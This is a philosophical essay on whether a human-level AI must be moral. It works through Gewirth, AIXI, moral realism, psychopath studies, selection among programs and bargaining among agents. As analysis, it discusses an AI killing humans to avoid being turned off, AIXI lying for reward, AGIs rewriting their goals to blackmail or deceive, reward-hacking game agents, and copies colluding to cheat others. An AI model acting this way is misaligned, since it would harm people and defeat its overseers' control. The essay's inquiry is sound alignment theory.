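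AIXI does need consistent predictions, a requirement of reason that it meets perfectly. An agent that gave a probability of 2/3 to each of two incompatible reward rules would misjudge the value of its actions and could lose reward. Contradictory claims about rights, however, do not harm AIXI unless they affect its reward.

### If AIXI is not an agent

A Kantian can reply that AIXI is not an agent in the relevant sense. Korsgaard says of an animal that "its desires are its will", and this seems true of AIXI as well. It never considers whether reward is a reason to act. The first line of Gewirth's argument is about someone who chooses a purpose, and AIXI didn't choose its purpose. Kornai similarly holds that something that goes through the motions of action without a voluntarily selected goal is an instrument, and that its creator is responsible for what it does.

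The reply seems fair as far as it goes, and it means that AIXI is not a counterexample to the thesis that every true agent is committed to morality. But there is some disagreement about where agency begins. Kornai himself sets a low bar. He thinks that any machine capable of nondeterministic computation, in which more than one next step is open, has the essential features of an agent. On that test, letting AIXI choose freely between equally good actions might be enough, a result most Kantians would not expect. In *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, the slides for a talk, Kornai (2025) suggests that agents have to declare themselves, and that by doing so they submit to Gewirth's principle. AIXI would make the declaration only if it expected more reward from doing so.

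But the reply also narrows the conclusion, because the definition of AGI does not require a program to choose its own purposes. An essay on Oxford University Press's blog (2015) makes this point about superintelligence. Even if Kant was right that rational agents converge, this would apply only to agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and a machine could be extremely good at manipulating its environment without having any. Such a machine could still do everything people fear.

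To restore the necessity claim, a defender has to add that no program can reach human level without being a reflective agent. This is somewhat plausible, since a finite program of that level probably has several conflicting goals and would do better if it could notice an impulse and consider whether to act on it. But it can do that by checking the impulse against its strongest goal. For example, a machine with an impulse to tidy the factory could check whether tidying would lead to more paperclips. Korsgaard would say that it had stopped too soon, because it should also question whether paperclips are worth making. Perhaps it should, but many capable people never question their deepest aims, so the defender needs to show that stopping there would make the machine worse at something people can do.

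People also show that being committed to a morality is different from holding one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* describes us as "agents who are rationally committed to morality", and that description includes murderers. Similarly, anyone who accepts the rules of arithmetic is committed to the correct answer to a long multiplication, but they may get it wrong or never attempt it. So every step of Gewirth's argument could be correct, and an AGI could still make the mistake, common among people of the same intelligence, of not holding the morality to which its agency commits it.

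A defender might hope that more intelligent machines would make fewer of these mistakes. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers compared what Hume's and Kant's views imply if machines keep designing more intelligent successors. On Hume's view, intelligence places no limits on values, so the outcome depends on the values that designers give the first machines and on whether later ones keep them. People couldn't expect to last long among machines that valued science and were neutral about human survival. On Kant's view, a fully rational system is fully moral, so if intelligence brings rationality, rapid growth in intelligence would bring rapid growth in morality.

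Chalmers saw a risk as well as a benefit in the Kantian forecast. Later machines might decide that the values their designers gave them were irrational and reject them, which would make the machines harder to control even if their own values were better. He leaned towards Hume but wasn't certain. He pointed out that nobody has shown that every AI must keep its goals separate from its reasoning, or that people do.

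He also doubted the Kantian forecast's link between intelligence and rationality. Kant's "rationality" may already have morality built into it, in which case it need not increase with intelligence. AIXI makes this doubt more concrete because it predicts and plans skillfully without ever evaluating whether its goal is worth pursuing. Better reasoning would help a machine follow Gewirth's proof, but it would also help the machine notice that it could reject the proof's premises without becoming worse at predicting or planning.

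## The argument that understanding morality brings moral motives

Gewirth tried to derive morality from the bare fact that an agent acts for a purpose. A more familiar argument starts from knowledge. A very intelligent machine would find out what is right, its supporters say, and would then want to do it. The argument has three premises:

1. There are moral truths, which hold whatever anyone thinks or wants.
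2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent would learn them.
3. Learning them gives an agent a motive to act on them.

If all three are true, any sufficiently intelligent agent has a motive to act morally. Häggström (2021) calls this combination of views the "Moral Realism Tall Order" in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*. In his stronger version of the third premise, knowing what is right compels the agent to do it. Under the weaker premise, a machine could want to leave Gewirth's museum guard in peace and still lock him up because it wanted the painting more.

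The word "sufficiently" also weakens the argument's support for the necessity claim, which covers every program of human-level intelligence. People have that level of intelligence and still disagree about much of ethics. If human-level intelligence doesn't guarantee that a person learns the moral truths, it presumably doesn't guarantee that a program does. A defender can say that the guarantee begins far above human level, but then the argument doesn't apply to an AGI of human-level intelligence.

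### How many philosophers accept the premises

Bourget and Chalmers's *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* reports the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers on 100 questions. A reader's comment on Daily Nous' *What Philosophers Believe* puts support for moral realism at 62.1 per cent. Philosophers were much more evenly divided on moral motivation. Of the 1,429 counted on the survey's page for that question, 41.0 per cent favoured internalism, which ties moral judgement to motivation, and 39.3 per cent favoured externalism, which denies the tie. Another 11.7 per cent were undecided. In the survey's comparison with 2009, which includes people unfamiliar with the issue, support for internalism fell from 34.9 to 29.6 per cent, while support for externalism rose from 29.8 to 33.2 per cent.

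Metaethicists, who specialise in questions about the nature of morality, are just as divided. Dung reports that 65.4 per cent of them favour realism, 41.2 per cent internalism and 44.8 per cent externalism. The argument needs both realism and internalism, and if metaethicists' answers to the two questions were unrelated, about 27 per cent would accept both. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, so the true figure is probably lower. The premises could still be true, but anyone who uses the argument has to defend them.

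### Would every intelligent agent learn the moral truths?

The survey didn't cover the second premise. Dung says that scepticism about moral knowledge plays only a minor role in current debates. But the premise is that every agent above some level of intelligence will acquire moral knowledge, which is a stronger claim than that such knowledge is possible.

Some realists who doubt the orthogonality thesis compare morality with science and mathematics. We would expect a machine far cleverer than any human to know calculus and accept evolution, even though we can imagine a brilliant reasoner who denies evolution. These realists argue that such a machine would also work out the moral truths, and see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

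The comparison leaves out how an agent discovers its mistakes. If a machine gets its calculus wrong, its bridges may fall down. If it denies evolution, it will fail to predict that bacteria become resistant to a drug. But a machine can hold a false view about cruelty without contradicting itself or making a wrong prediction. If two moral views are both consistent and fit the same observations, the machine can't use its skill at prediction to choose between them.

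A realist can answer that we recognise some moral truths directly by thinking about them. Thinking about Parfit's man, who doesn't care about agony on future Tuesdays, may convince us that his indifference makes no sense. People may learn moral truths in this way, but the realist still has to explain why every agent that predicts and plans well must also have this kind of insight. Bostrom says that even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who fully understands them, an agent could choose means to its ends flawlessly and still lack some faculty it needs to understand those facts.

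### Knowing without caring

Hume would reject the third premise, but Bostrom's thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Besides the two reasons given earlier, Bostrom argues that a machine's design could be so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a human belief or desire. If engineers could still make such a machine pursue any given goal, we couldn't learn much about it from a theory of how beliefs motivate people.

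Dung instead grants his opponents internalism in a strong, unconditional form, and argues that their conclusion still doesn't follow. His argument relies on amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well and may give excellent ethical advice, but feel no motivation to follow it. Internalists don't usually deny that such people could exist. They say that an amoralist's words, like those of the unrepentant criminal in court, don't express a genuine moral judgement.

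Internalism is therefore a view about what counts as a moral judgement, and it doesn't predict how an intelligent machine will behave. Suppose a superintelligence says that killing is wrong and then turns everybody into paperclips. A strong internalist would conclude that it never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, which Dung says "is not comforting."

This creates a dilemma for the argument. If internalism is true, an agent hasn't made a moral judgement until it has the motive, so the second premise already assumes that intelligence brings moral motives. If internalism is false, an agent can know every moral truth and not care. Many internalists hold a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A machine may not meet such a condition.

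Even if the argument showed that superintelligences must hold a particular morality, that might not be reassuring. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them. Häggström discusses a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximise pleasure. A machine that followed it would convert all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are not very efficient at that. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humans would keep the Milky Way and give up the other galaxies.

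### The soldier and the general

Müller and Cannon argue that a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also be able to question its goal. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They call the soldier's ability instrumental intelligence and associate the general's with general intelligence.

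Müller and Cannon then imagine AlphaGo+++, a far more powerful version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. In the usual stories about dangerous AI, such a machine realises that it can't win if somebody turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. To reach these conclusions, it has to reason about more than the game. Müller and Cannon see no good reason why it couldn't also conclude that keeping promises is better than breaking them, or that "some things are more important than me winning at Go".

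Häggström replies that a machine may be able to consider a claim without being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, but greater intelligence makes it harder to accept false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. For a machine that cares only about Go, Häggström says, "better" means "wins more games". If keeping a promise doesn't affect the number of wins, the claim that keeping it is better is false in the machine's sense of "better".

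This reply seems incomplete, because the machine can presumably also understand what other people mean by "better". Häggström deals with this by giving moral words a meaning that doesn't depend on the machine's goal. Suppose an act is bad if it breaks the Ten Commandments. The machine can work out that killing everybody would break them and is therefore bad in that sense. But its goal is to win at Go, and it has no reason to care about the Commandments unless they help it win. Only something like the Tall Order would make the discovery matter to it.

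The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximiser couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems is a better goal. Häggström answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim. He later acknowledged some circularity in this answer, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal such as making paperclips, and the Tall Order would undermine that assumption. AIXI's equation describes an agent with a fixed goal, so at least for ideal agents we don't have to assume that such a goal is coherent.

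Häggström allows that reflection could change a machine's final goal in special circumstances. For example, a stronger machine whose goal is to preserve ecosystems might read the paperclip maximiser's code and demand that it adopt the same goal. If the maximiser refuses, the stronger machine will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. If the maximiser agrees, the stronger machine will maintain a heap the size of Mount Kebnekaise, containing 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximiser works out that agreeing leads to more paperclips and rewrites its goal. It never judges that ecosystems matter more than paperclips, and it would have accepted a terrible goal on the same terms.

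Müller and Cannon can still point out that people do revise their goals on ethical grounds. Dung replies that a machine's final goal may be more like a human drive to breathe or eat, which people don't reason themselves out of. Hunger strikers are a difficult case for this reply, though they presumably still feel the drive to eat while they resist it. Dung also replies that goals and reasoning may be separate in machines even if they aren't in people.

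Häggström suggests that people change their goals partly because they don't know what their final goals are, or whether they have any. He thinks the paperclip maximiser is rigid because it knows exactly what its goal is. His closest human example is a drug addict who robs his elderly mother to pay for heroin. The example illustrates how somebody can pursue an aim with determination, and perhaps great ingenuity, whatever moral arguments they hear. It may not persuade his critics, many of whom would say that the addict's reasoning has gone wrong.

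### How children learn

Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, bases his argument on child development. Babies learn about the world by forming expectations and correcting them, and they most need to predict the people around them. To predict people well, they need to represent what others want and believe, even when it differs from their own wants and beliefs. Railton compares this to the way a foraging animal builds a map that isn't centred on its own position. The same ability helps a child recognise that an act harms somebody or that a person is untrustworthy.

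The evidence he cites suggests that children don't get their ethics only from instruction:

- By nine months, infants can work out other people's goals from their behaviour.
- In their second year, they try to help an adult who is failing at a task, even a stranger, with no promise of a reward.
- At three or four, they resist rules from people in authority if they think the rules are unduly harmful or unfair, and they give these reasons for resisting.

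Brain imaging suggests that moral judgement relies on a network that people also use for remembering, imagining the future and working out what others are thinking, rather than on a region specific to morality. Railton warns that it is too early for a definitive account, but the findings fit his suggestion that moral sensitivity and general learning have a common basis.

This is a good reason to expect a capable machine to know a lot about what harms and offends people. But Railton asks for more than knowledge. He says an artificial system could respond to others without sharing their feelings if it modelled their inner states skilfully and gave "intrinsic weight" to their goals when making decisions. Learning to predict people would explain the modelling, but it would not obviously lead the system to give their goals intrinsic weight. A confidence trickster, for example, may model his victim's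 hopes very accurately and give them no weight.

The toddlers who help strangers seem both to model other people and to care about them. Their behaviour doesn't show that the modelling caused the caring, because evolution may have given them a disposition to help as well as an ability to learn. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might necessarily be excellent at moral reasoning, but says that Bostrom's thesis is about what a superintelligence would want.

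### What psychopaths know

Railton's main evidence that a lack of moral sensitivity has wider disadvantages is research on psychopaths, which finds serious deficits in their attention, impulse control and ability to foresee bad outcomes, including for themselves. Philosophers also use psychopaths as possible examples of people who know what is wrong and don't care, which assumes that psychopaths do know what is wrong.

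One way to test whether psychopaths understand morality is to see whether they can distinguish moral wrongs from breaches of convention. *Psychopaths and blame* explains that children as young as three usually can. These children say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting somebody is wrong whatever the teacher says. In a small study by the psychologist James Blair, psychopaths did badly at this, tending to say that no transgression was acceptable, even with permission. *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies* describes his participants as psychiatric patients with a legal classification of psychopathic disorder.

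Blair's result could mean that psychopaths can't tell the difference, perhaps because they lack empathy, but it could also mean that patients condemned everything to appear reformed. In *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* (2012), Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl tried to reduce this problem by giving 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy a forced-choice version of the task, in which condemning everything would not help. Total psychopathy scores did not predict how well the prisoners performed, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy scores did. Aharoni and colleagues concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong, which is weaker than showing that they do know.

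Later findings are mixed, and some of the disagreement may come from what the tests measure. Several studies using standard moral dilemmas found no impairment in psychopaths' judgements about harming people. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that those dilemmas mostly test abstract principles. Its experiments tested judgements about physical harm and emotional distress separately, and found an effect of psychopathy on moral judgement. *Rational, emotional, or both?* found that four components of psychopathy were related to people's moral decisions in contrasting ways, which could explain why studies using an overall psychopathy score conflict.

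*Beyond Trolleyology* describes another experiment, which came closer to separating knowledge from personal standards. Researchers asked some online participants whether they found an action acceptable and asked others whether society would find it acceptable. The results suggest that people high in psychopathy differ from other people both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

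The research therefore doesn't establish that psychopaths have full moral knowledge without the motive. Even if they sorted every case correctly, an internalist could say they were only applying other people's labels. But intelligent psychopaths are a problem for the argument either way. If they know what is wrong and don't care, then knowledge doesn't ensure a motive, and if they don't know, then human-level intelligence doesn't ensure moral knowledge.

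Railton could object that such people aren't a fair test because they have cognitive deficits. However, he accepts that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent by conventional measures and do well for a long time by exploiting others. And a machine that lacks concern for others may not have the deficits that accompany this lack in people. A chess program, for example, predicts threats to its king very well without caring about anyone.

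### Philosophical ability

In the online discussion of an early draft of *General purpose intelligence*, the computer engineer Wei Dai suggested another link between intelligence and goals. A machine might need "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, by which he meant something like the ability to solve confusing problems that are hard to state formally. This ability might also reliably lead to one particular goal. Every machine above that point would then have the same goal, even if its designers had tried to prevent it.

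Armstrong replied that we don't know enough about philosophical reasoning to rule this out or to call it likely. In another reply, someone asked why "philosophical ability" should lead to a shared goal any more than "mathematical ability" would. Dai answered that thinking about goals resembles thinking about decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. Both deal with what an agent ought to do, and better decision theory could make a machine more powerful.

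Newcomb's problem is an example. You can take a closed box, or both that box and an open one containing a small sum. A very reliable predictor has put a large sum in the closed box only if it foresaw that you would leave the open one. An agent that follows causal decision theory considers only what its choice can cause. Since the closed box is already full or empty, the agent takes both boxes and usually gets only the small sum. If it hears about the game early enough, it may rewrite itself to take only the closed box. But Dai argued that the rewritten agent would still handle some cases badly, such as dealings with agents who lived before the change. An agent that could think philosophically about decision theory might avoid being stuck with these flaws.

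Dai observed that people can use philosophy to improve their decision theories and tend to use it to choose their goals, whereas animals and the programs of the time did neither. One underlying ability might explain both. Philosophers also tend to dislike arbitrariness, so an ideal philosopher might decide that every goal is arbitrary except seeking pleasure and avoiding pain.

A critic in the discussion objected that an agent with a clear goal does not advance that goal by abandoning it as arbitrary. This seems right, and it matches Dung's point about the paperclip maximiser. Such a machine has a reason to fix a flaw in its decision theory, because the flaw may lead it to make fewer paperclips, but it has no such reason to change its goal. Dai answered that humans hardly have goals in this strict sense, which may be why philosophy can change what we pursue. If the first very intelligent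 machines were as unclear about their goals as we are, philosophy might change what they pursue too.

The pattern is weak evidence, because humans are the only species in it that does philosophy, and human philosophers haven't agreed on a goal. But Dai was mainly objecting to Armstrong's statement that convergence is "very unlikely", and that objection is reasonable, because nobody knows enough about how philosophical reasoning works to be that confident.

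### What AIXI would do with a moral truth

Suppose AIXI can predict every moral judgement that people make, and is choosing what to tell a customer. It expects a reward of 0.8 for a lie and 0.7 for the truth, and nothing it says will affect later rewards. It therefore lies, even though it correctly predicts that everybody who heard about the lie would condemn it.

Now suppose there is a 1 in 4 chance that the customer will see through the lie and withhold the reward. The lie's expected reward is then only 0.6, so AIXI tells the truth. AIXI knew equally well in both cases that people would call the lie wrong, and its action changed because the expected reward changed.

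Moral truths are harder for AIXI to learn than people's moral judgements. If AIXI would receive the same percepts whether cruelty really is wrong or people only think it is, it cannot tell the two cases apart and has no use for the distinction. But if moral truths influence what people say or how they give rewards, AIXI can learn to predict that influence.

An externalist could say that AIXI knows the lie is wrong and doesn't care, which would make AIXI a counterexample to the third premise. An internalist would probably say that AIXI knows only what people call wrong, which would make it a counterexample to the second premise.

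### When the dispute is about the word

A critic can answer that AIXI is not fully intelligent, because it can't question its goal. This follows if "intelligence" is meant in Müller and Cannon's broader sense. Häggström prefers to treat all intelligence as instrumental, since he can't think of any part of it that doesn't serve some goal.

The two sides of this argument could agree about everything AIXI does and still disagree about whether to call it fully intelligent. Müller and Cannon grant that a machine with superhuman instrumental ability is possible, though they have serious doubts. They also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could cause significant damage. If they are right about the damage, Yudkowsky's objection to "thick" definitions applies here too.

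Armstrong shows how much the wording matters. It sounds plausible that all rational beings designed by humans would follow the same morality, but ridiculous that all "superefficient algorithms" designed by humans would accomplish the same task. He also quotes an online commentator who asked how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry.

An AGI could presumably criticise its own goal when asked, and AIXI would do so if it expected a reward. Requiring the program to also give up its goal after a convincing criticism adds a condition about its motives, which many people would fail too.

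Part of the disagreement is substantive, not verbal. Müller and Cannon suspect that superhuman skill at achieving goals would require understanding agents, intentions and ethical reflection. If a machine couldn't acquire that understanding without also revising its own goals, then a fixed goal would limit what it could do.

Dung's evidence against such a limit comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to increase a reward that its designers specify. They can choose almost any reward, and programs become very skilled at getting it even when it makes little sense as a goal. Some programs trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever because this collected points. Dung leaves open whether designers would have an equally wide choice of rewards when training a machine to handle the full range of complex real-world tasks. He also doubts that his reasoning applies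 to systems that don't learn from rewards, because it is less clear what their final goals would be.

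## Selection, bargaining and cooperation among agents

The arguments from agency and from moral knowledge both concern what one agent would conclude by thinking. Many people would instead trace morality to agents' need to live with one another. Agents that share a world need to make deals, keep promises and avoid damaging fights. Perhaps every society of intelligent programs would therefore develop a moral code, either because programs without one die out or because each program finds that having one helps it achieve its goals.

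### Competition for computing power

Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, imagines a society of intelligent programs that live in a simulated world and build further programs. Their designers can try out many goals at first, but he expects them to lose control eventually. The programs compete for limited computing power. Those that seek more of it tend to get more, so they spread while the others die out. Soon most of the programs aim to compete for resources, whatever goals the society began with.

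A small advantage in growth rate is enough for one kind of program to far outnumber another. Suppose two kinds start out equally common. One uses all its resources to copy itself and grows by 10 per cent per round, while the other uses some of its resources to help strangers and grows by 5 per cent. After 100 rounds, the first kind outnumbers the second by about 105 to 1.

Hutter expects competition among programs to make them more intelligent, until each is as close to AIXI as its computing power allows. This is an argument for convergence, which the necessity claim needs, but the agents don't converge on anything like a morality. Hutter expects them to limit their hostility only where that is in their own interest. He compares this to the way economic competition has largely replaced war, because modern weapons make most wars a loss for both sides. He considers it mostly an open question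 how a society of AIXIs would behave.

Selection also takes time, and a newly built program has not been through it. The first AGI could have any goal its builders managed to give it, so Hutter's argument can't establish anything about every AGI. It is also unclear whether selection would determine the survivors' final goals. Because of instrumental convergence, a patient paperclip maximiser would also gather resources and copy itself. It would compete just as well as a program whose final goal is to acquire resources, until it started spending its own on paperclips.

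Selection can favour kindness as well. Railton cites evidence that toddlers help strangers, and selection presumably helped to produce that behaviour. Heylighen traces all our values to selection. But which traits survive depends on the conditions, such as whether helpful agents can recognise and avoid cheats. Hutter mentions societies where competition might be much weaker, such as one with a single powerful government or one that works like a beehive. He thinks these could be more peaceful, but that their members might lose much of their privacy and freedom.

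### What a life is worth when copies are cheap

In Hutter's view, people value their own lives because evolution selects organisms that do, and societies value lives because a person is expensive to raise and replace. He thinks our moral code mostly follows these facts. Because copying a program costs almost nothing, he expects a society of programs to value each life much less.

Hutter supports this with examples of things that lost value as they became easier to replace. Machines lowered the value of physical labour, and information became cheaper as it moved from handwritten documents to printed books and then to electronic files. A program with a backup from yesterday could take up a dangerous sport, since it would lose at most one day. He suggests that it may be ethically acceptable to freeze, modify or even kill AIs at will if they are abundant or have backups, and that laws against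 experimenting on them may never emerge.

Hutter's forecast of what such a society would come to believe is plausible. It is much weaker as ethics, because how easily somebody can be replaced is a separate question from whether it is wrong to kill them. People don't generally think that a person matters less for having an identical twin. If the forecast is right, two equally intelligent societies could disagree about killing simply because only one of them could easily copy its members. A defender of the necessity claim could reply that both societies follow one deeper principle, such as not destroying what nobody can restore, but that principle would stop protecting a program once somebody had backed it up.

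### Rewriting a goal to win trust

Selection replaces some agents with others, whereas bargaining might change the goal of an agent that survives. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops Bostrom's point that an agent may need to become trustworthy to get good deals.

In one of their examples, an AGI wants help from a woman called Alice. Suppose her help is worth 10 units of utility to the AGI, and it promises her a reward that would reduce its utility by 2. Once she has helped, it has nothing to gain by giving her the reward. Alice foresees this and refuses, so the AGI gets nothing. Now suppose it visibly changes its utility function so that breaking a promise reduces its utility by 5. It would then rather keep its promise than break it, so Alice helps. The AGI ends up with 8 instead of 0, so it has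 reason to make the change even under its original utility function.

Miller and colleagues give three conditions that are likely to hold in most cases where an AGI would do this:

- It expects to do better by its old utility function if it changes to the new one.
- It cares how other agents will treat it.
- Others can observe its utility function, at least in part.

Reputation can sometimes serve the same purpose, but an agent that can rewrite itself has less reason to protect its reputation, because it can cheat now and make itself trustworthy later. Once everybody knows that it could make itself honest, it also looks suspicious if it doesn't. Miller and colleagues compare this to a spell that people could cast before a first date or a criminal trial to force themselves to tell the truth, so that anyone who didn't cast it would seem to have something to hide.

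A more intelligent AGI would understand such situations better, so its intelligence would influence which goal it ended up with. Whether this contradicts Bostrom's thesis depends on how one reads it:

- *Strong orthogonality:* in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal.
- *Weak orthogonality:* for more or less any level of intelligence and any final goal, there is some environment in which they are compatible.

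Miller and colleagues present their examples as evidence against strong orthogonality only. (Yudkowsky's "strong form" is a different claim, that an agent can pursue paperclips without any blind spot.) They accept the full thesis for an AGI that is by far the most powerful agent, since it need not care what others think of it. Weak orthogonality is enough to refute the necessity claim, because a single environment in which an AGI can lack the morality is a counterexample.

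The changes also don't have to make the agent nicer. If two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, and one can see that the other would hate to accept less than $80, the other will probably get $80. An AGI might likewise give itself a desire for revenge, or make itself a more convincing blackmailer.

Even honesty can be a disadvantage. Miller and colleagues imagine an AGI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only the AGI knows which. An attacker stays away if he knows the castle is strong, destroys it if he knows it is weak, and only raids the fields if he is unsure. If he knows that the AGI can't lie, it will announce a strong castle, so he can infer from its silence that the castle is weak. If he knows that it can lie, he learns nothing from its announcements and always raids. Suppose the AGI loses 10 units of utility if the castle is destroyed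 and 2 if the fields are raided. An AGI known to be unable to lie then loses 5 on average, while one known to be able to lie loses 2.

Bargaining could reverse a goal. In another example, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to both objects. They then meet a powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips and threatens war unless they share its tastes. They agree because peace would allow so many extra thumbtacks that it is the better choice under their new goal. The former paperclip maximiser ends up hating paperclips. An AGI that initially cared about people could presumably lose that concern in the same way. It could prevent this by refusing any later change that would be bad by the standard of its original goal.

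### When losing slightly is fatal

Miller and colleagues think the pressure would be greatest in a "hyper-competitive" environment, where many AGIs have the same technology and need the same resources to survive. Being slightly less competitive than the others is fatal, and the AGIs don't cooperate to limit the competition. Each can gain a little by giving less weight to its original goal and more to whatever makes other agents treat it well. Those that don't do this die, so the survivors give their original goals almost no weight and might all end up with nearly the same utility function.

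The AGIs might also end up with different goals. If an aggressive agent does well against a passive one, but two aggressive agents ruin each other, a stable society would contain some of each. The AGIs could also agree to keep, say, half the weight on their original goals, though each would worry that the others were secretly cheating.

This result is about the strongest support that bargaining gives the necessity claim. The shared goal would probably include loyalty to useful allies, which is part of most moralities. But it would include loyalty only because disloyal agents lose allies, and loyal allies could still rob everyone else together. The result also applies only under the four extreme conditions, whereas the claim covers every AGI.

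### Playing against a twin

Some kinds of cooperation require neither a new goal nor a reputation. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is your payoff and the second is the other player's:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

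Suppose you think the other player will cooperate with probability $q$, whatever you do. Cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$, and defecting has an expected payoff of $5q+(1-q)=1+4q$. Defecting is better by $1+q$, so you should defect however much you trust the other player. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Now suppose the other player is your twin, who thinks as you do, and you expect your choices to match with probability $p$. If you cooperate, your twin probably does too, and your expected payoff is $3p$. If you defect, you get 1 when your twin matches you and 5 when it doesn't, so your expected payoff is $p+5(1-p)=5-4p$. Cooperating is better when

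$$3p>5-4p,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{5}{7}\approx0.71.$$

With $p=0.9$, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. With $p=0.6$, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

Neither calculation gives any weight to the other player's welfare. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma*, Yudkowsky imagines playing against an agent that wants only paperclips and feels no pain when we betray it. It cares as little about human deaths as we care about its paperclips. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides would do better if both cooperated than if both defected, but neither would have shown any moral concern for the other.

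### Yudkowsky's objection to AIXI*tl*

In 2003 Yudkowsky claimed on an AGI mailing list that there was a fair test, scored purely by reward, on which a person would beat AIXI*tl*, Hutter's computable version of AIXI. Shane Legg guessed that the test involved recognising true Gödel statements. Yudkowsky replied that AIXI*tl* would probably do better than people at that, because it could learn whatever rule the examiners used. His objection concerned situations like the prisoner's dilemma. He argued that because AIXI can't reason about itself, it would fail to see the symmetry when it played against a copy of itself, and would defect.

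AIXI predicts its percepts but not its own next action. According to *The Problem with AIXI*, AIXI's method of prediction assumes a barrier between its own reasoning and the programs that might be producing its percepts. Its twin's reasoning is on the other side of that barrier, so AIXI can't use its own decision to cooperate as evidence about what its twin will do.

AIXI could still learn to cooperate in some cases. A rule that gives a reward of 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting is computable, so AIXI would come to believe it if its moves and its twin's matched often enough. But if both copies start by defecting, each gets 1 in every round, as it would against a stranger who always defects. Unless one of them tries cooperating, they may never find out they are twins.

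AIXI is meant to be an ideal agent, so its failure in the prisoner's dilemma matters, even if a few chosen games are a poor test of a mind because any feature that helps in one game may do harm in another. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard model of how self-interested agents can miss out on a shared benefit. AIXI fails there by its own standard, because it gets less reward than it could. If it recognised its twin, it would earn more reward without caring any more about others.

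### Agents that predict each other

Two AIXIs also cannot model each other correctly, because AIXI's hypotheses include no exact model of an AIXI. To learn what another agent will do, an agent must give some weight to the true hypothesis about it, a condition researchers call a grain of truth.

Adding the missing hypothesis doesn't solve the problem. Suppose Ann adds Bob's present policy to her list of hypotheses. This changes her beliefs and may change her best policy. When Bob adds her new policy to his list, his best policy may change too, which would make Ann's list out of date again. The solution has to be a set of hypotheses that already includes the policies of the agents who use it.

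Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein found such a set in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). They used a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what a program will do, even a program that consults the oracle. A program could query the oracle about its own next action and then do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, but the oracle can avoid this paradox by answering such questions at random. An agent that uses this set of hypotheses has a grain of truth even when its environment contains other agents as powerful as itself. The result also appears in Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*.

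Such agents can learn to predict each other, but this needn't make them cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* cites Kalai and Lehrer, who showed in 1993 that ideal learners with a grain of truth come close to a Nash equilibrium when they play a repeated game. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The only Nash equilibrium of a one-off prisoner's dilemma is for both players to defect. When the game is repeated, cooperation can be an equilibrium, but so can defecting forever.

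### Agents that predict themselves

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein's agents still treat their own policy as separate from the world they predict. In November 2025, a group at Google that included Hutter proposed removing this separation. The agents in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* have beliefs about the whole universe, including the agent itself. Each agent predicts its own actions along with its percepts, so it can treat its actions as evidence about what similar agents will do. When it plays against an exact copy of itself, it expects the copy to match its choice, and it cooperates.

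This is reasoning by evidential decision theory, in which you choose the action you would most like to learn you had taken. Causal decision theorists, who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, would defect. They argue that your choice doesn't affect your twin's, and that you do better by defecting whatever your twin does. The Google researchers think that evidential reasoning is right for an agent that is part of its world, but philosophers still disagree about this.

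Agents may be similar because they share an origin, like two AI systems built from the same base model, or because they independently found the same solution to a problem. The researchers prove that an agent using a universal prior always expects some connection between its own policy and its environment. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe how an agent decides. Describing two unrelated agents then takes about 2,000 bits, while describing an agent and its copy takes only a little more than 1,000. The prior gives shorter descriptions more weight, so the agent starts out inclined to believe that others resemble it. But that connection may be far too weak for cooperation, which in the earlier example required the agents' choices to match with a probability above 5/7.

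The researchers also prove that, with a grain of truth, these agents come close to a new kind of equilibrium. Each agent does what is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of other agents. This equilibrium allows cooperation that a Nash equilibrium rules out. The agents still cooperate to increase their own rewards, and two copies could just as well cooperate to cheat a third party.

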